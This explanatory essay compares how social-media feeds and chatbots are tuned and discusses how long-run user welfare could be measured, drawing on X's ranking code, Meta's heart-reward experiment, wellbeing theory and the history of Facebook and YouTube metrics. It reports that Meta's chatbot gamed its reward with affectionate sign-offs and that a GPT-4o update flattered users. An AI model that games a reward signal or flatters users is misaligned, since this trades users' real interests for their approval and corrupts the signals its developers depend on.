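# Measuring long-run user welfare for conversational AI: lessons from recommender systems

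## How feeds and chatbots are tuned

A recommender system is software that chooses and orders the items, such as posts or videos, that each user sees. Facebook, YouTube, X and LinkedIn each depend on one. A chatbot, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT or Anthropic's Claude, writes replies to whatever its user types. The companies that run these products adjust them constantly and need a way to tell whether each adjustment improved them. Most of what they measure happens within seconds or days, such as a click, a thumbs-up or a return visit the following week.

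Long-run user welfare is how well a person's life goes over weeks, months or years as a result of using a product, given a stated definition of "well". Companies that run recommender systems have spent more than a decade trying to measure it or to find a usable proxy, which is something they can measure now in place of an outcome that is harder or slower to measure. Chatbot companies now face the same problem. How much they can borrow from recommender systems depends on how each product works and where it uses measurements.

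### Ranking a feed

X, formerly Twitter, published much of its recommendation code in March 2023, so outsiders can follow how its "For You" feed works step by step. Li and Gao (2026) rebuilt that version in *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?*. When a user opens the feed, the system gathers about 1,500 candidate posts, roughly half of them from accounts the user follows. A simple statistical model narrows the pool. A neural network then estimates, for each remaining post, the probability that the user will reply to it, repost it, like it, open the author's profile, watch the video or react negatively. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (2026) calls each of these predictions a "head". It also describes the filters for posts that are too old, unsafe or already familiar to the user, and a last stage that mixes in advertisements.

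These predictions all concern engagement, meaning what a user does with an item. To turn them into an order, the system multiplies each probability *p* by a weight *w* and adds up the results:

score = *w*₁*p*₁ + *w*₂*p*₂ + … + *w*ₖ*p*ₖ

The post with the highest score goes first. In 2023 a reply had a weight of 13.5, a repost 1.0 and a like 0.5. In August 2026 X published new weights that cut the reply weight to 5.0. The table scores two invented posts, counting only these three actions and keeping the repost and like weights at their 2023 values.

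| Post | Chance of a reply | Chance of a repost | Chance of a like | Score, reply weight 13.5 | Score, reply weight 5.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holiday photo | 1% | 5% | 20% | 0.285 | 0.200 |
| Argument about parking | 3% | 1% | 4% | 0.435 | 0.180 |

Under the older weight the argument comes first, although the user is five times as likely to like the photo. Under the newer one the photo wins. Nothing about the user or the posts has changed between the two columns. Li and Gao put the distinction well: estimating the probabilities is forecasting, while setting the weights is a judgment by the platform about what each reaction is worth. (Across a whole feed the August change did far less than it does here. In their rebuilt system the old and new orderings correlated at 0.995.)

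Because the score adds its terms together, a post can also make up for a lack of one reaction with more of another. At the 2023 weights, one percentage point of reply probability counted as much as 27 points of like probability. Li and Gao argue that this substitution helps posts from unreliable sources, which draw more one-click reactions and fewer replies than other posts with the same total engagement. They tried 2,083 sets of weights in simulation, and 74.3% of them made the problem worse. A rule that held a post back until it had enough predicted replies and quotations worked better. The experiment used simulated users, but it suggests that changing the weights may not fix a badly built score.

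Other platforms use much the same design. Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues (2024), in *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking*, drew on a workshop whose participants included people from seven large platforms. They describe the core of a typical ranking system as a weighted sum of engagement predictions, often with hundreds of further terms and adjustments. Some terms don't measure engagement, such as a quality score, which rates an item against a fixed standard whether or not the user liked it. Engagement can also count against a post. The Knight First Amendment Institute pointed out at the time that Twitter's 2023 formula gave a large negative weight to the chance that a user would mark a post "not interested".

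### Tuning a chatbot

A chatbot writes its replies instead of sorting existing posts. It starts as a language model that can continue a piece of text, and its developer then trains it to continue in ways people find useful. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the usual sequence for ChatGPT. The company first fine-tunes the model on examples of ideal replies, some written by people and some by existing models. It then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model writes replies to a prompt, a set of reward signals rates them, and training makes highly rated kinds of reply more likely.

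People cannot read and rate every reply that a model produces during training, so a second model, the reward model, does most of the rating. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), annotators compare two replies to the same prompt and pick the better one. Developers fit the reward model to many thousands of such choices. A common version, the Bradley–Terry model, gives each reply a number *r* and sets the probability that a person prefers reply A to reply B at

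1 / (1 + e^−(*r*A − *r*B))

Two replies with equal scores should each be chosen half the time, and a reply that leads by one point should be chosen about 73% of the time. The judgments can also come from another AI model, which compares replies against written principles. In either case, developers usually add a "KL penalty" for drifting too far from the starting model, because a reward model is unreliable on replies unlike those it was fitted to.

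The closest published chatbot equivalent of a feed's ranking weight comes from Meta. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) used the heart, or "Love" reaction, that people could leave on a reply from the Meta AI chatbot. Only about 0.1% of messages got one. They trained a reward model on a million examples, in which they deliberately over-represented hearts, to estimate the probability that a reply would receive a heart, given up to ten earlier turns. They then trained three chatbots that differed only in the weight on predicted hearts, which was 0, 0.1 or 0.3. All three had a weight of 0.7 on helpfulness and 0.3 on safety.

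Real users left 9.7% more hearts at the lower weight and 28% more at the higher one than with no weight on hearts. Both versions scored lower on helpfulness and safety, and helpfulness fell further at the higher weight. The tone became more "positive and bubbly". Training that pushed too hard for hearts produced a chatbot that kept signing off with lines like "Bye! Sending Love!", which can attract hearts without helping users.

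Han and colleagues chose hearts partly because they correlated with retention, meaning whether and how often users come back. They did not train on retention itself, and they caution that such slow signals are much harder for a reward model to predict.

### Tests, holdouts and four kinds of objective

Before releasing a change, a company usually runs an A/B test. It randomly assigns users to the new version or the old one, then compares the two groups. Because the assignment is random, any difference beyond random noise is an effect of the change. Cunningham and colleagues say these launch tests usually last one to two weeks.

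A holdout lasts longer. The company releases the change to nearly everyone but withholds it from a randomly chosen group, sometimes for years. Twitter moved to engagement ranking in 2016 and kept one group of users on a mostly chronological feed. Researchers later reported that this group saw about 38% fewer posts a day.

How long a test runs can change its result considerably. When Facebook gave some users a semi-chronological feed in 2018, their time on the site was down 3% after ten days and still falling when the test ended. In a separate experiment in 2020, the drop averaged 20% over three months. The two experiments were designed differently, so duration doesn't explain the whole gap. Facebook got clearer evidence from a holdout group whose feed ranking used fewer quality terms, such as the one against clickbait. After a month, these users were more active by most measures and viewed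 about 0.4% more posts, but after two years they were less active. The first month's results alone would have misled the company about long-run activity, let alone welfare.

A metric can serve as an objective in several places, so a claim like "platforms maximize engagement" is vague unless it specifies which one. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish four levels. The right-hand column adds the nearest chatbot equivalent of each.

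| Level | Typical metrics for a feed | Chatbot counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Company goal | Daily active users, revenue, share of views going to rule-breaking posts | Weekly and daily active users, revenue |
| Team goal over 6–12 months, against a holdout | Change in daily users, posts viewed, quality | None in OpenAI's 2025 list of model checks |
| Launch test over 1–2 weeks | Change in clicks, posts viewed, quality | Thumbs up and down, side-by-side preferences, usage patterns |
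| Ranking weight | Predicted clicks, predicted quality | Weight on each reward signal, such as correctness, safety or user approval |

At the company level, the two industries look alike in using user numbers to measure success. OpenAI's leaders had hoped for a billion weekly users by the end of 2025. Palazzolo and Drew reported a new high of 910 million, still short of that target, in *OpenAI’s GPT-5 Dip; Why Agents Are Hard to Evaluate*. OpenAI has also cited record daily and weekly user numbers as evidence of its growth.

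In its 2025 account of how it reviews a model before release, OpenAI describes automated evaluations, expert trials, safety checks and small A/B tests, but not holdouts, in which a random group of users goes without an update for months. The company may run holdouts without publishing them. Frequent updates also make them hard to run. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT in about a year, so a group kept on an old version would soon be using a very different product.

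A metric that predicts user feedback well can become unreliable once a chatbot is trained to raise it. Across ten versions of Meta's chatbot, none of them trained directly for hearts, the reward model's average score correlated at 0.95 with the change in hearts that users left. The score is therefore a good way to check before launch whether a new version will get more hearts. But once the score became a training target, the chatbot could raise it with an affectionate goodbye. OpenAI had a similar problem when it added thumbs-up and thumbs-down data to the reward signals for its April 2025 GPT-4o update, which it withdrew within days because the model flattered users.

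### Fast signals and slow effects

A like arrives in seconds, but losing a skill or drifting away from friends takes months. In *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI*, Denton, Davani and colleagues at Google (2026) gave the name "alignment myopia" to the habit of steering chatbots by the fast signals while paying too little attention to the slow effects.

The paper's argument starts from an implicit assumption in RLHF. Training on people's judgments of single replies makes sense if what users prefer in the moment reliably predicts what will benefit them over time. That assumption fails when a behaviour pleases people immediately but harms them through repetition. Daily reassurance can comfort a person but keep them from ever examining their own part in a quarrel. A finished essay can satisfy a student who needed the practice of writing it. Someone rating one reply cannot see the repetition,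 so the ratings don't account for it. The paper argues that written principles help only partly, because developers still generally apply them to isolated outputs.

Better evidence exists, but it tends to arrive late. Diary studies and panels that follow people over time are hard to run at scale, and their results are hard to attribute to a particular model behaviour when so much else is going on in a person's life. By the time the results appear, the developer has finished the model, and Denton and colleagues say the findings rarely influence the objectives or training data of the next one. They see a precedent in recommender systems, where companies moved from clicks to "long-term value" and then mostly defined value as retention or sustained engagement. These measures covered a longer period but did not show whether users were better off.

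The paper is a review and a proposal, with no new experiment, and the evidence it cites varies in strength. One cited study followed cancer specialists for a year and found that early productivity gains came with a gradual loss of expertise. Other cited claims, such as the effect of chatbots on collective memory, are speculation by the researchers who made them. Denton and colleagues also acknowledge that AI companions can reduce loneliness, that carefully designed AI tutoring can support learning, and that model behaviour is only one cause among many. The case for measuring delayed outcomes still holds, because it does not depend on chatbots being harmful on balance. The existing signals would be enough if approval in the moment predicted long-run benefit well, but testing that requires measuring long-run benefit.

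### Where chatbots differ from feeds

A feed can only show what somebody has posted, however badly a platform such as X sets its weights. A chatbot composes new text, and reinforcement learning can produce behaviour that no one wrote or asked for, like the affectionate sign-offs at Meta. Chatbot developers also lack some of the platforms' better tools, because a chatbot's reply normally has one reader. A popular post reaches many people, so one quality rating covers many views, and the platform can check whether people who usually disagree both respond well to the post, which Cunningham and colleagues report is often a sign of quality.

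A platform can change a feed's ranking weight without retraining the model that makes the predictions, but changing a reward weight means training the chatbot again. In Meta's case, that training took 256 high-end processors one to two days. The new weight may then affect replies of every kind.

People also use chatbots for an unusually wide range of things. OpenAI and a Harvard economist sampled 1.58 million ChatGPT messages, and *What ChatGPT Users Want* summarizes their finding that 28.3% of conversations were for guidance, 28.1% for writing and 21.3% for seeking information. The mix also varies between products. According to The Information, coding made up 4.2% of ChatGPT use and 36.9% of Claude use in two studies from the same day in 2025. A single signal therefore covers some activities much better than others. Hearts at Meta clustered in personal writing, recommendations and what the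 researchers call "AI bonding", while someone who wanted a spreadsheet formula fixed probably left without giving one. A chatbot trained to earn hearts would learn mostly from the conversations where they cluster.

Privacy limits who can check any of this. Many social media posts are public, so Li and Gao could study a collection of election posts from X without the company's internal logs. Chatbot conversations may contain a diagnosis or details of a marriage, and outside researchers cannot simply collect them. Even within the company that runs the chatbot, having people read conversations to rate their quality is an intrusion.

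Platforms long treated more time on a feed as a good sign. OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) rejects that measure for ChatGPT and instead asks whether people did what they came to do. It adds: "Often, less time in the product is a sign it worked." That is plausible for a question about lab results, but hard to confirm from usage data, because a user who leaves after one reply may have got the answer or given up.

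## Deciding what counts as a user being better off

OpenAI counts ChatGPT as successful when people leave having done what they came to do. If a student asks a chatbot for a finished essay every week and gets one, every conversation passes this test, whether or not the student is better off by the end of the year. Researchers can't tell from more usage data whether the student is better off until someone decides what "better off" means.

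*Positive Alignment* (Laukkonen, Krier et al., 2026) sorts philosophers' theories of wellbeing into four families. Hedonic theories equate wellbeing with happiness, meaning pleasure, good moods, contentment and little suffering. Conative (or desire) theories equate it with getting what you want, including what you wish you wanted. Objective list theories hold that some things, such as close relationships, autonomy and understanding, are good for people whether or not they want or enjoy them. Perfectionist theories emphasize developing human capacities, such as courage and practical wisdom, and using them well.

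Each family has a familiar weakness. The usual objection to hedonism is a thought experiment about an "experience machine", which would supply any experiences you liked while you lay in a tank. Many people say they would refuse to plug in, which suggests they care about more than how life feels. Desire theory is the dominant view among economists and philosophers, according to two writers quoted in *AI Wellbeing* (2025), but people often want things they later regret. An objective list avoids both problems, but it can count something as good for a person who does not care about it.

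Laukkonen and colleagues decline to choose a single theory of well-being. They describe how the different goods can support one another, with virtues helping people achieve meaningful goals and those achievements bringing satisfaction and happiness. That is plausible over a lifetime, but when a user has an essay due on Friday, the theories imply different responses from a chatbot.

### One student, five targets

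To train a chatbot, a company needs a target it can at least try to measure, not just a theory. The table applies five possible targets to the student's request.

| Target | What the chatbot does with the weekly request | Sign of success |
|---|---|---|
| Momentary satisfaction | Writes the essay quickly and praises the topic | A thumbs-up |
| Choices endorsed on reflection | Writes it if the student, thinking calmly, would stand by handing the work over | The student still approves at the end of term |
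| Life satisfaction and mood | Does whatever leaves the student happier over the months, which in a bad week may mean writing it | Better answers to questions about the student's life and feelings |
| Progress on the user's own goals | Asks what the student wants from the course, then writes or teaches accordingly | The student reaches that goal |
| Capabilities and independence | Helps with an outline and a draft, and does less each week | A good essay written alone |

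*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which sets out how Anthropic wants its chatbot to behave, accepts forms of reliance that "a person would endorse on reflection". Its example is someone who asks for a piece of code and doesn't want to learn how to write it. The answer changes if the person has said they want to improve. On this view, a chemistry student might reasonably hand over an essay for a compulsory history course, while a history student probably shouldn't. But nobody observes what a user would endorse on reflection, so the chatbot has to ask or guess, and the same document warns it against assuming too much about what a user "really" wants.

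Life satisfaction and mood are easier to score. *(Re)Politicizing Digital Well-Being* (Docherty and Biega, 2022) describes the standard approach, which combines good moods, the absence of bad moods, and a person's overall judgment of their life. One widely used questionnaire asks people how far they agree with statements such as "I am satisfied with my life". These scores allow comparisons between very different users, but they are only distantly related to a chatbot's help with a student's essay, because the student's life satisfaction depends far more on friends, money and health than on any one piece of software.

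The student's own goals are easier to find out, but a student usually has several, which may include passing the course, learning to write and getting some sleep. A chatbot that asks only what the student wants tonight will learn about the deadline but may miss the other goals.

Capabilities raise a different measurement problem. They are part of what psychologists call eudaimonic wellbeing, which means living well by developing and using one's capacities. Docherty and Biega cite a review that found 45 versions of this idea in the literature and 63 measures of it. For the student, at least, an obvious test is to set an essay to be written without the chatbot. Denton and colleagues cite studies in which people who used AI in place of a skill they needed to learn gained a false sense of competence, so a student's own report of having learned a lot is weak evidence.

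Docherty and Biega add a structural account of wellbeing, which looks at conditions such as income, housing and access to health care. Suppose the student asks the chatbot for essays because they work night shifts at a warehouse. If the chatbot coaches them instead, they might end up tired and fail the course. The chatbot can't fix the shifts, but a team that ignores them could easily conclude that the student lacks discipline when they actually lack time.

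### When more use means less benefit

Recommender research explains how people can keep choosing something and still end up worse off. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) compares a platform to a party host who sees a guest finish a bowl of potato chips and refills it. The guest may have loved the chips, or may be hoping someone will take the bowl away.

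Their model gives each user two selves. An impulsive self reacts to the item on the screen. A deliberate self looks ahead and decides whether to open the app at all. Four quantities describe a session:

- *p*, which they call "moreishness", is the chance that an item hooks the impulsive self, so that the user moves on to the next one without deciding to.
- *q*, the "span", is the chance after each item that the deliberate self still wants more.
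- *v* is the average value of an item to the deliberate self, for as long as that self wants more.
- *W* is the value of whatever else the user could do in the time one item takes.

The deliberate self wants 1/(1 − *q*) items on average and gains *v* − *W* from each. After that it has had enough, but the user leaves only when an item fails to hook the impulsive self. This overrun lasts *p*/(1 − *p*) items on average, and each one costs *W*, because the user gets nothing from it and could be doing something else. Adding the two parts gives

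expected session length = 1/(1 − *q*) + *p*/(1 − *p*)

expected utility = (*v* − *W*)/(1 − *q*) − *pW*/(1 − *p*)

If the utility would be negative, the deliberate self stays away, and both quantities are zero.

For content with *v* = 2, *W* = 1 and *q* = 0.8, the user wants five items. The table shows what happens as a platform makes the content more moreish and changes nothing else.

| Moreishness *p* | Items wanted | Overrun | Session length | Utility |
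|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 1 | 6 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 5 | 4 | 9 | 1 |
| 0.833 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 0 |
| 0.85 | – | – | 0 (user quits) | 0 |

A platform that maximizes session length stops at the fourth row, where consumption has doubled and the benefit to the user is gone. If it goes one small step further, the user abruptly quits, which is baffling from the platform's side because every earlier step raised engagement. The platform in this model wants to help its users, but it can observe session length and not utility.

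Moreishness can benefit users, up to a point, if more moreish content is also more enjoyable. If *v* = 2 + *p*, utility rises from 5 to about 6.5 as *p* goes from 0 to 0.55, then falls. Session length keeps growing until *p* reaches about 0.9, where the user consumes more than 14 items for no net gain.

The problem can arise even without an impulsive self. With *p* = 0, raising the span from 0.8 to 0.9 while cutting the value of each item from 2 to 1.3 doubles the session from five items to ten and lowers utility from 5 to 3. Kleinberg and colleagues give the example of a long series of instructional videos where one short video would have been enough. A chatbot can similarly spread one answer over eight messages. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that whenever the content that maximizes engagement is strictly worse for the user than the best available content, it must either be more moreish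 or have a longer span and a lower value.

The two goals coincide when the same content comes out on top for both, as when impulse plays no part and the changes that lengthen a session also make its items better. They nearly coincide when no available content is very moreish and all of it has roughly equal value. Kleinberg and colleagues put a bound on the loss. If *p* never exceeds *a*, and every *v* lies within *b* of some typical value *v*₀, then maximizing engagement costs the user at most

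2*b* × (session length at the user's best content) + *a*(*v*₀ + *b*)/(1 − *a*)

With *a* and *b* both 0.05, a typical value of 2 and a best session of five items, that comes to about 0.6 out of a possible utility of about 5, so engagement would be a decent guide. A company can't tell from session lengths alone whether it is in that situation, so it needs other evidence, such as whether people say they were glad they stayed.

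The model also rests on an openly stated value judgment that the deliberate self's preferences are the person's "actual" ones. That seems right for the bowl of chips, but it is less obvious for someone who planned to work all evening and instead spent it happily talking to a friend.

For chatbots, the larger gap is the formula's assumption that using the product never changes the user. The formula holds *W*, the value of the user's alternatives, fixed. But a student who stops writing gets worse at it, which makes the alternative to asking the chatbot less attractive. The formula would count this decline as an increase in utility. In the third row of the table, cutting *W* from 1 to 0.5 raises utility from 1 to 5.5, although the content is no better and the user's other options are worse.

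It therefore matters what a team compares the product with. In *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior*, Uğurel and Yabe (2026) study systems that suggest places to go, where a bad suggestion can waste an hour in traffic. They propose two tests. Under the first, the system recommends an outing only if the user's enjoyment will probably exceed the cost of the trip. Under the second, it recommends an outing only if the user is unlikely to regret passing up the best alternative. If no outing qualifies, it recommends nothing. They had to try this on simulated travellers because nobody can observe how a real person's evening would otherwise have gone. A chatbot that writes a student's essay could easily pass the first kind of test, because the essay is better than handing in nothing, but fail the second, because the student would have gained more by writing it.

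### Four facets and three tensions

A single number for value also hides cases where a chatbot helps one part of a person's life and harms another. Denton and colleagues divide wellbeing into four facets and contrast the early benefits of AI with the risks of long use for each one.

| Facet | Early benefits | Risks of long use |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive | Less mental effort, faster work, a partner for brainstorming | Weaker recall, critical thinking and expertise; skills never learned |
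| Social | Advice, company, rehearsal for hard conversations | Less patience with other people; withdrawal; a distorted sense of one's part in a conflict |
| Affective | Comfort and relief from distress | Emotional dependence; less tolerance for disagreement or delay |
| Identity and agency | Confidence; room to explore who one is without being judged | Less trust in one's own judgment; loss of ownership over one's work; in extreme cases, reinforced delusions |

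Using a chatbot for the weekly essay probably improves the student's mood but weakens their writing. Effects also depend on who uses the chatbot and how. Denton and colleagues cite evidence that AI companions help people who already have a moderate social network, while adolescents who confide only in chatbots can lose some of their sense of meaning and connection. People who write with AI but keep control of the main ideas can still feel that the work is theirs. An average over all users would hide most of these differences.

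In *Position*, Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026) argue that companies should offer at least one widely accessible, opt-in mode trained and evaluated for long-term wellbeing. They define long-term wellbeing as how far an interaction supports a person's functioning and life outcomes over a longer period. They organize the decisions a developer has to make in designing this mode around three tensions, labelled When, Who and How.

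The question of "when" concerns the conflict between immediate and long-term wellbeing, which underlies alignment myopia. Anderson and colleagues propose judging a whole series of conversations by later outcomes, such as users' clarity, regret and progress toward their goals.

The question of whose welfare counts matters because a user's interests can conflict with other people's. The student's classmates wrote their own essays and may compete for the same grades, but training on the student's approval gives the classmates' interests no weight. *Contextual Multi-Objective Optimization* (2026) makes the same point about requests that involve another person's data or a risk to the public, and notes that combining many people's preferences into one ranking is also hard.

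"How" concerns the tension between the user's choice and the chatbot's guidance. Anderson and colleagues describe three roles a chatbot can take. A concierge does what the user asks, so it writes the essay for the student. A collaborator thinks the request through with the user, so it works on a draft with the student. A coach challenges the user, so it asks to see the student's attempt. Anderson and colleagues argue that today's chatbots default to the concierge role even when the user needs something else, and they want users to choose the role.

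They limit the proposal to emotional support and life guidance, and consider immediate preference a reasonable objective for coding, summarizing and similar work. That boundary seems too sharp, because the cognitive risks in the Google paper arise from tasks that resemble ordinary productivity work, such as a request for an essay or a junior programmer's request for code.

### The charge of paternalism

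Optimizing a chatbot for anything beyond momentary satisfaction may lead it to resist what its user has just asked for. One objection is that a company has no right to decide what is good for people. Accounts of wellbeing are contested, and a popular chatbot could nudge millions of users toward its maker's idea of a good life while presenting this as help. Anderson and colleagues also cite research showing that heavy-handed guidance provokes resistance, so it may not work.

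Training on user approval, the current default, also makes a value judgment, because it counts a user's reaction now but not their view next month. A company therefore can't avoid choosing a definition of "better off", but that doesn't justify any particular choice.

A better answer is to let users set the goal. Laukkonen and colleagues distinguish "consented guidance", in which people authorize a system to help them meet their own longer-term aims, from "technocratic imposition", in which someone else defines or enforces those aims. The student might say in September, "I want to write well by June, so don't write my essays for me." Someone else might want a chatbot that simply follows instructions, and Laukkonen and colleagues would allow that too.

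Users can also make the final decision. Under Anderson and colleagues' proposal, a chatbot that disagrees must briefly explain why, citing the user's stated goals or the evidence, and the user can overrule it or switch modes. Similarly, under Anthropic's constitution, if a user wants a bug fixed in a way Claude thinks is wrong, Claude can voice its concerns but should still try to fix it that way.

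In the two-selves model, the impulsive self can also use the override. Suppose the student switches from coach to concierge the night before the deadline. If the chatbot complies, the promise made in September has achieved little, but if it refuses, it is enforcing a goal the student has just withdrawn. One compromise would be to let the student decide in September that any such switch takes effect the next morning. This would help only people who thought to ask for it, and those who rely most on a chatbot's approval may be the least likely to choose a coach.

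Relying on choice may also let companies avoid responsibility. Docherty and Biega criticize technology companies for doing this by treating digital wellbeing as a matter of personal self-control. A menu of modes could have the same effect if the company blamed the student for staying in concierge mode. Anderson and colleagues concede that defaults, labels and the framing of the menu still steer people, and they want auditors to check all three.

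The remaining limits apply to the company itself. Anthropic says Claude should not flatter users or foster excessive engagement or reliance that isn't in their genuine interest, and should be "engaging" only in the way a trusted friend is. Anderson and colleagues would make companies disclose whether each mode optimizes for engagement, immediate satisfaction or longer-term outcomes. They would also set explicit limits on manipulation and unjustified agreement.

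Such limits are easier to defend against the charge of paternalism than a general instruction to make people flourish, because people who disagree about the good life can still agree that a product shouldn't flatter them into dependence. But these limits don't settle whether to write the essay. They also depend on the company's willingness to keep them when they cost money, and Anthropic's constitution describes Claude as central to the company's commercial success.

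### What a team has to write down

Denton and colleagues conclude that developers should state whose welfare they are optimizing, over what period, according to which values, and how the benefits and harms should be distributed. Developers could publish these decisions in a document like OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how the company intends its models to behave. *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes it as something that users, researchers and policymakers can "read, inspect, and debate".

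The team first has to decide whose welfare counts. For a homework tool, that might mean only current users, or also students who gave up on it, classmates who never used it, and people who will later depend on what the students learned. If the tool failed the students who gave up on it, leaving them out would make it look better than it is.

The measurement period should match the time the effect takes to appear. A week is long enough to see whether the student met the deadline, but a loss of writing skill might take a term or more to appear. A team can use several periods, as long as it says in advance which one it will rely on if the results conflict.

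Choosing a scale includes deciding whether to combine the facets. Suppose the tool makes students 0.2 standard deviations less stressed and 0.2 standard deviations worse at writing. (A standard deviation is the usual spread of a measure across people.) An index that weights the two equally would show no change, whereas reporting them separately would show both the benefit and the loss. The scale also needs a fixed comparison, such as students without access to the tool, so that a decline in what users can do alone isn't mistaken for a benefit.

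The weight a team gives to harm to a few users can reverse its decision to release an update. For example, an update might raise life satisfaction by 0.02 SD for 990,000 people and lower it by 1 SD for another 10,000. The average change is a gain of about 0.01 SD, so a team that looks only at the average would release it. If the team counts each unit of loss three times, the result is a loss of about 0.01 SD, and the team would not release it. No formula gives the right weight. The team should choose it before seeing the results, because afterwards it will be tempted to pick a weight that justifies the release.

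## What happened when platforms stopped maximizing time spent

Large platforms have changed what they optimize several times, usually saying the new target would serve users better. YouTube stopped maximizing clicks in 2012, Facebook moved away from time spent in 2018, and Instagram began hiding like counts from some users in 2019. Company statements and leaked documents now let researchers compare the stated aims with the results.

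### YouTube moves from clicks to minutes

YouTube began optimizing for time spent to fix a problem with its earlier goal. In 2011, its recommendation system maximized clicks. Cristos Goodrow, the engineer responsible for the system, described the problem in Business Insider's *The 'terrifying' moment in 2012 when YouTube changed its entire philosophy* (2015). Someone looking for footage of a fight would click on a promising thumbnail and find a man in his living room talking about the fight. They would try another video, then another, and the system counted each click as a success even though they hadn't found the footage.

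On 15 March 2012 YouTube made watch time the deciding measure. Views fell by about 20% in a day, but just as many people visited the site and they watched for longer. Cunningham and colleagues report that retention rose in the long run. Some creators phoned to complain about lost income, and one told Goodrow he would have to go back to work.

Watch time was clearly better than clicks at separating useful videos from misleading ones. *Why We Focus on Watch Time*, YouTube's explanation of the change to creators, also claimed that when viewers watch more, it "signals to us that they're happier". More viewing also brought in more revenue. The system now favoured videos that led to longer viewing sessions, including whatever people watched next. Like the platform in Kleinberg and colleagues' model, YouTube could observe how long a session lasted but not what the user got out of it.

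Writing for YouTube in 2021, Goodrow acknowledged the problem, recalling that he had stayed up late watching random videos when he could have been learning a language. By then YouTube was asking some viewers to rate videos from one to five stars, and it counted viewing as "valued watchtime" only if the rating was four or five. A model predicted the ratings of everyone else.

This metric excludes videos that people rate badly, but it is still measured in minutes, so a two-minute video that helps someone fix a tap counts one-sixtieth as much as a two-hour podcast that someone enjoys. Fortune (2019) reported that YouTube had two new metrics, one for "quality watch time" and one that still tracked total time on the site.

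### Time Well Spent

A well-known complaint about maximizing attention came from inside Google, YouTube's owner. In the 2013 slide deck *A Call to Minimize Distraction and Respect Users’ Attention*, Tristan Harris asked his colleagues for a design ethic that would reduce distraction. He argued that small features, such as notifications and endless scrolling, become enormous distractions when a company gives them to everyone.

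Harris also objected to the competition between companies. He told a conference covered by Fortune (2018) that Facebook, Snapchat, Netflix and others all compete for the same limited hours in the day. On this view, good intentions at one company don't help much, because a product that is easy to put down loses users' time to one that is harder to put down.

After pushing for change at Google for more than two years, Harris quit and started a campaign called Time Well Spent. Sentinel Colorado credits the campaign with eventually getting Apple and Google to build screen-time tools into their phones. But the slogan doesn't define "well", so a company could adopt it without changing much. Quartz made that complaint in the headline *Technology's "Time Well Spent" movement has lost its meaning*.

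In its results for the end of 2017, Facebook (2018) told investors that it had shown fewer viral videos to make sure people's time was "well spent". Time on the site fell by about 50 million hours a day, or roughly 5%. WGBH (2018) noted that daily users still rose from 1.37 billion to 1.4 billion, so the cut came to about two minutes per user per day.

### Facebook's "meaningful social interactions"

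That drop came before the larger change Facebook announced in January 2018. Mosseri (2018), then head of News Feed, wrote in *Bringing People Closer Together* that the feed would favour posts likely to start conversations, and posts from friends and family over those from publishers. Facebook called its new target "meaningful social interactions" (MSI).

Facebook gave wellbeing as its reason for the change. A month earlier, its *Hard Questions* (2017) had contrasted meaningful interactions with "passive consumption" of low-quality posts. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, said he expected time spent and some measures of engagement to fall.

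Facebook also had a business reason. Comments, likes and reshares had declined through 2017, according to internal documents described in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021). Staff feared that people would eventually stop using the site.

The company had little more than a month to decide how much each interaction should count. Metz, in *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*, describes how it did this. Staff surveyed more than 69,000 people in five countries about which kinds of feedback they found meaningful, and learned that it mattered more who had responded than how. They also looked at experiments in which some posts received a few extra likes or comments, and used the results to predict how many more posts people would write. The main weights for early 2018 were:

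| Interaction | Points |
|---|---|
| Like | 1 |
| Emoji reaction, or reshare without added text | 5 |
| "Significant" comment, message or reshare | 30 |

Facebook counted a comment as "significant", worth 30 points, if it contained roughly five different words. It multiplied the points for an interaction by 0.5 if the two people only belonged to the same group and by 0.3 if they were strangers. Ten significant comments between strangers therefore earned 10 × 30 × 0.3 = 90 points, whether the strangers were quarreling or offering condolences. That was as much as 90 likes from friends, which counted in full at one point each.

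The new target did what the business needed, slowing the decline in comments and mostly raising the number of daily users. The change in time spent is less clear. Hagey and Horwitz report that time on the platform fell, as Facebook had predicted, while Metz, citing an internal note from 2019, reports that people spent more time looking at their News Feeds. Both could be true if people spent less time elsewhere on Facebook.

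User satisfaction hardly changed. In a 2018 holdout test, MSI raised the number of people reporting the highest level of satisfaction by 0.5%, which would be an increase from 200 to 201 people in every 1,000. Other large tests found changes in satisfaction with the feed that were barely significant or not significant, and in repeated surveys that summer, many users said their feeds had got worse.

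Facebook also surveyed 100,000 people in 2018 to check whether it had improved wellbeing, as it had promised. It compared users who had the recent ranking changes with a six-month holdout group and found no difference in general wellbeing. If the two groups were the same size, the margin of error was about 0.01 standard deviations, so the survey would probably have detected an average gain as small as 0.02.

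The result shows that Facebook could hit its new target without a measurable gain in wellbeing, its stated reason for the change. It doesn't refute the theory that talking to friends is better for people than passive viewing, because MSI changed how often people saw several kinds of post at once, and some of the extra conversation was hostile.

### Rewarding the quarrel

In the autumn of 2018 Jonah Peretti, the head of BuzzFeed, emailed Facebook to say that its new ranking favoured divisive posts. His example was a BuzzFeed list mocking things white people say, which had drawn 16,000 comments, many from people arguing about race. Peretti had a stake because BuzzFeed depended on Facebook for traffic, but Facebook's own researchers were finding similar problems. One analysis in November 2018 found that links to BuzzFeed and 13 other popular publishers got more clicks when the comments on them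 were more negative.

Political parties in several countries told Facebook they had adapted to the change. One Polish party's social media team estimated that its posts had gone from 50% to 80% negative as a result. This is the party's own account of its motives, and the publisher analysis shows only a correlation. Early tests of a partial fix provided better evidence. When Facebook gave less weight to the comments and shares it predicted civic and health posts would get further down a chain of reshares, less false content spread.

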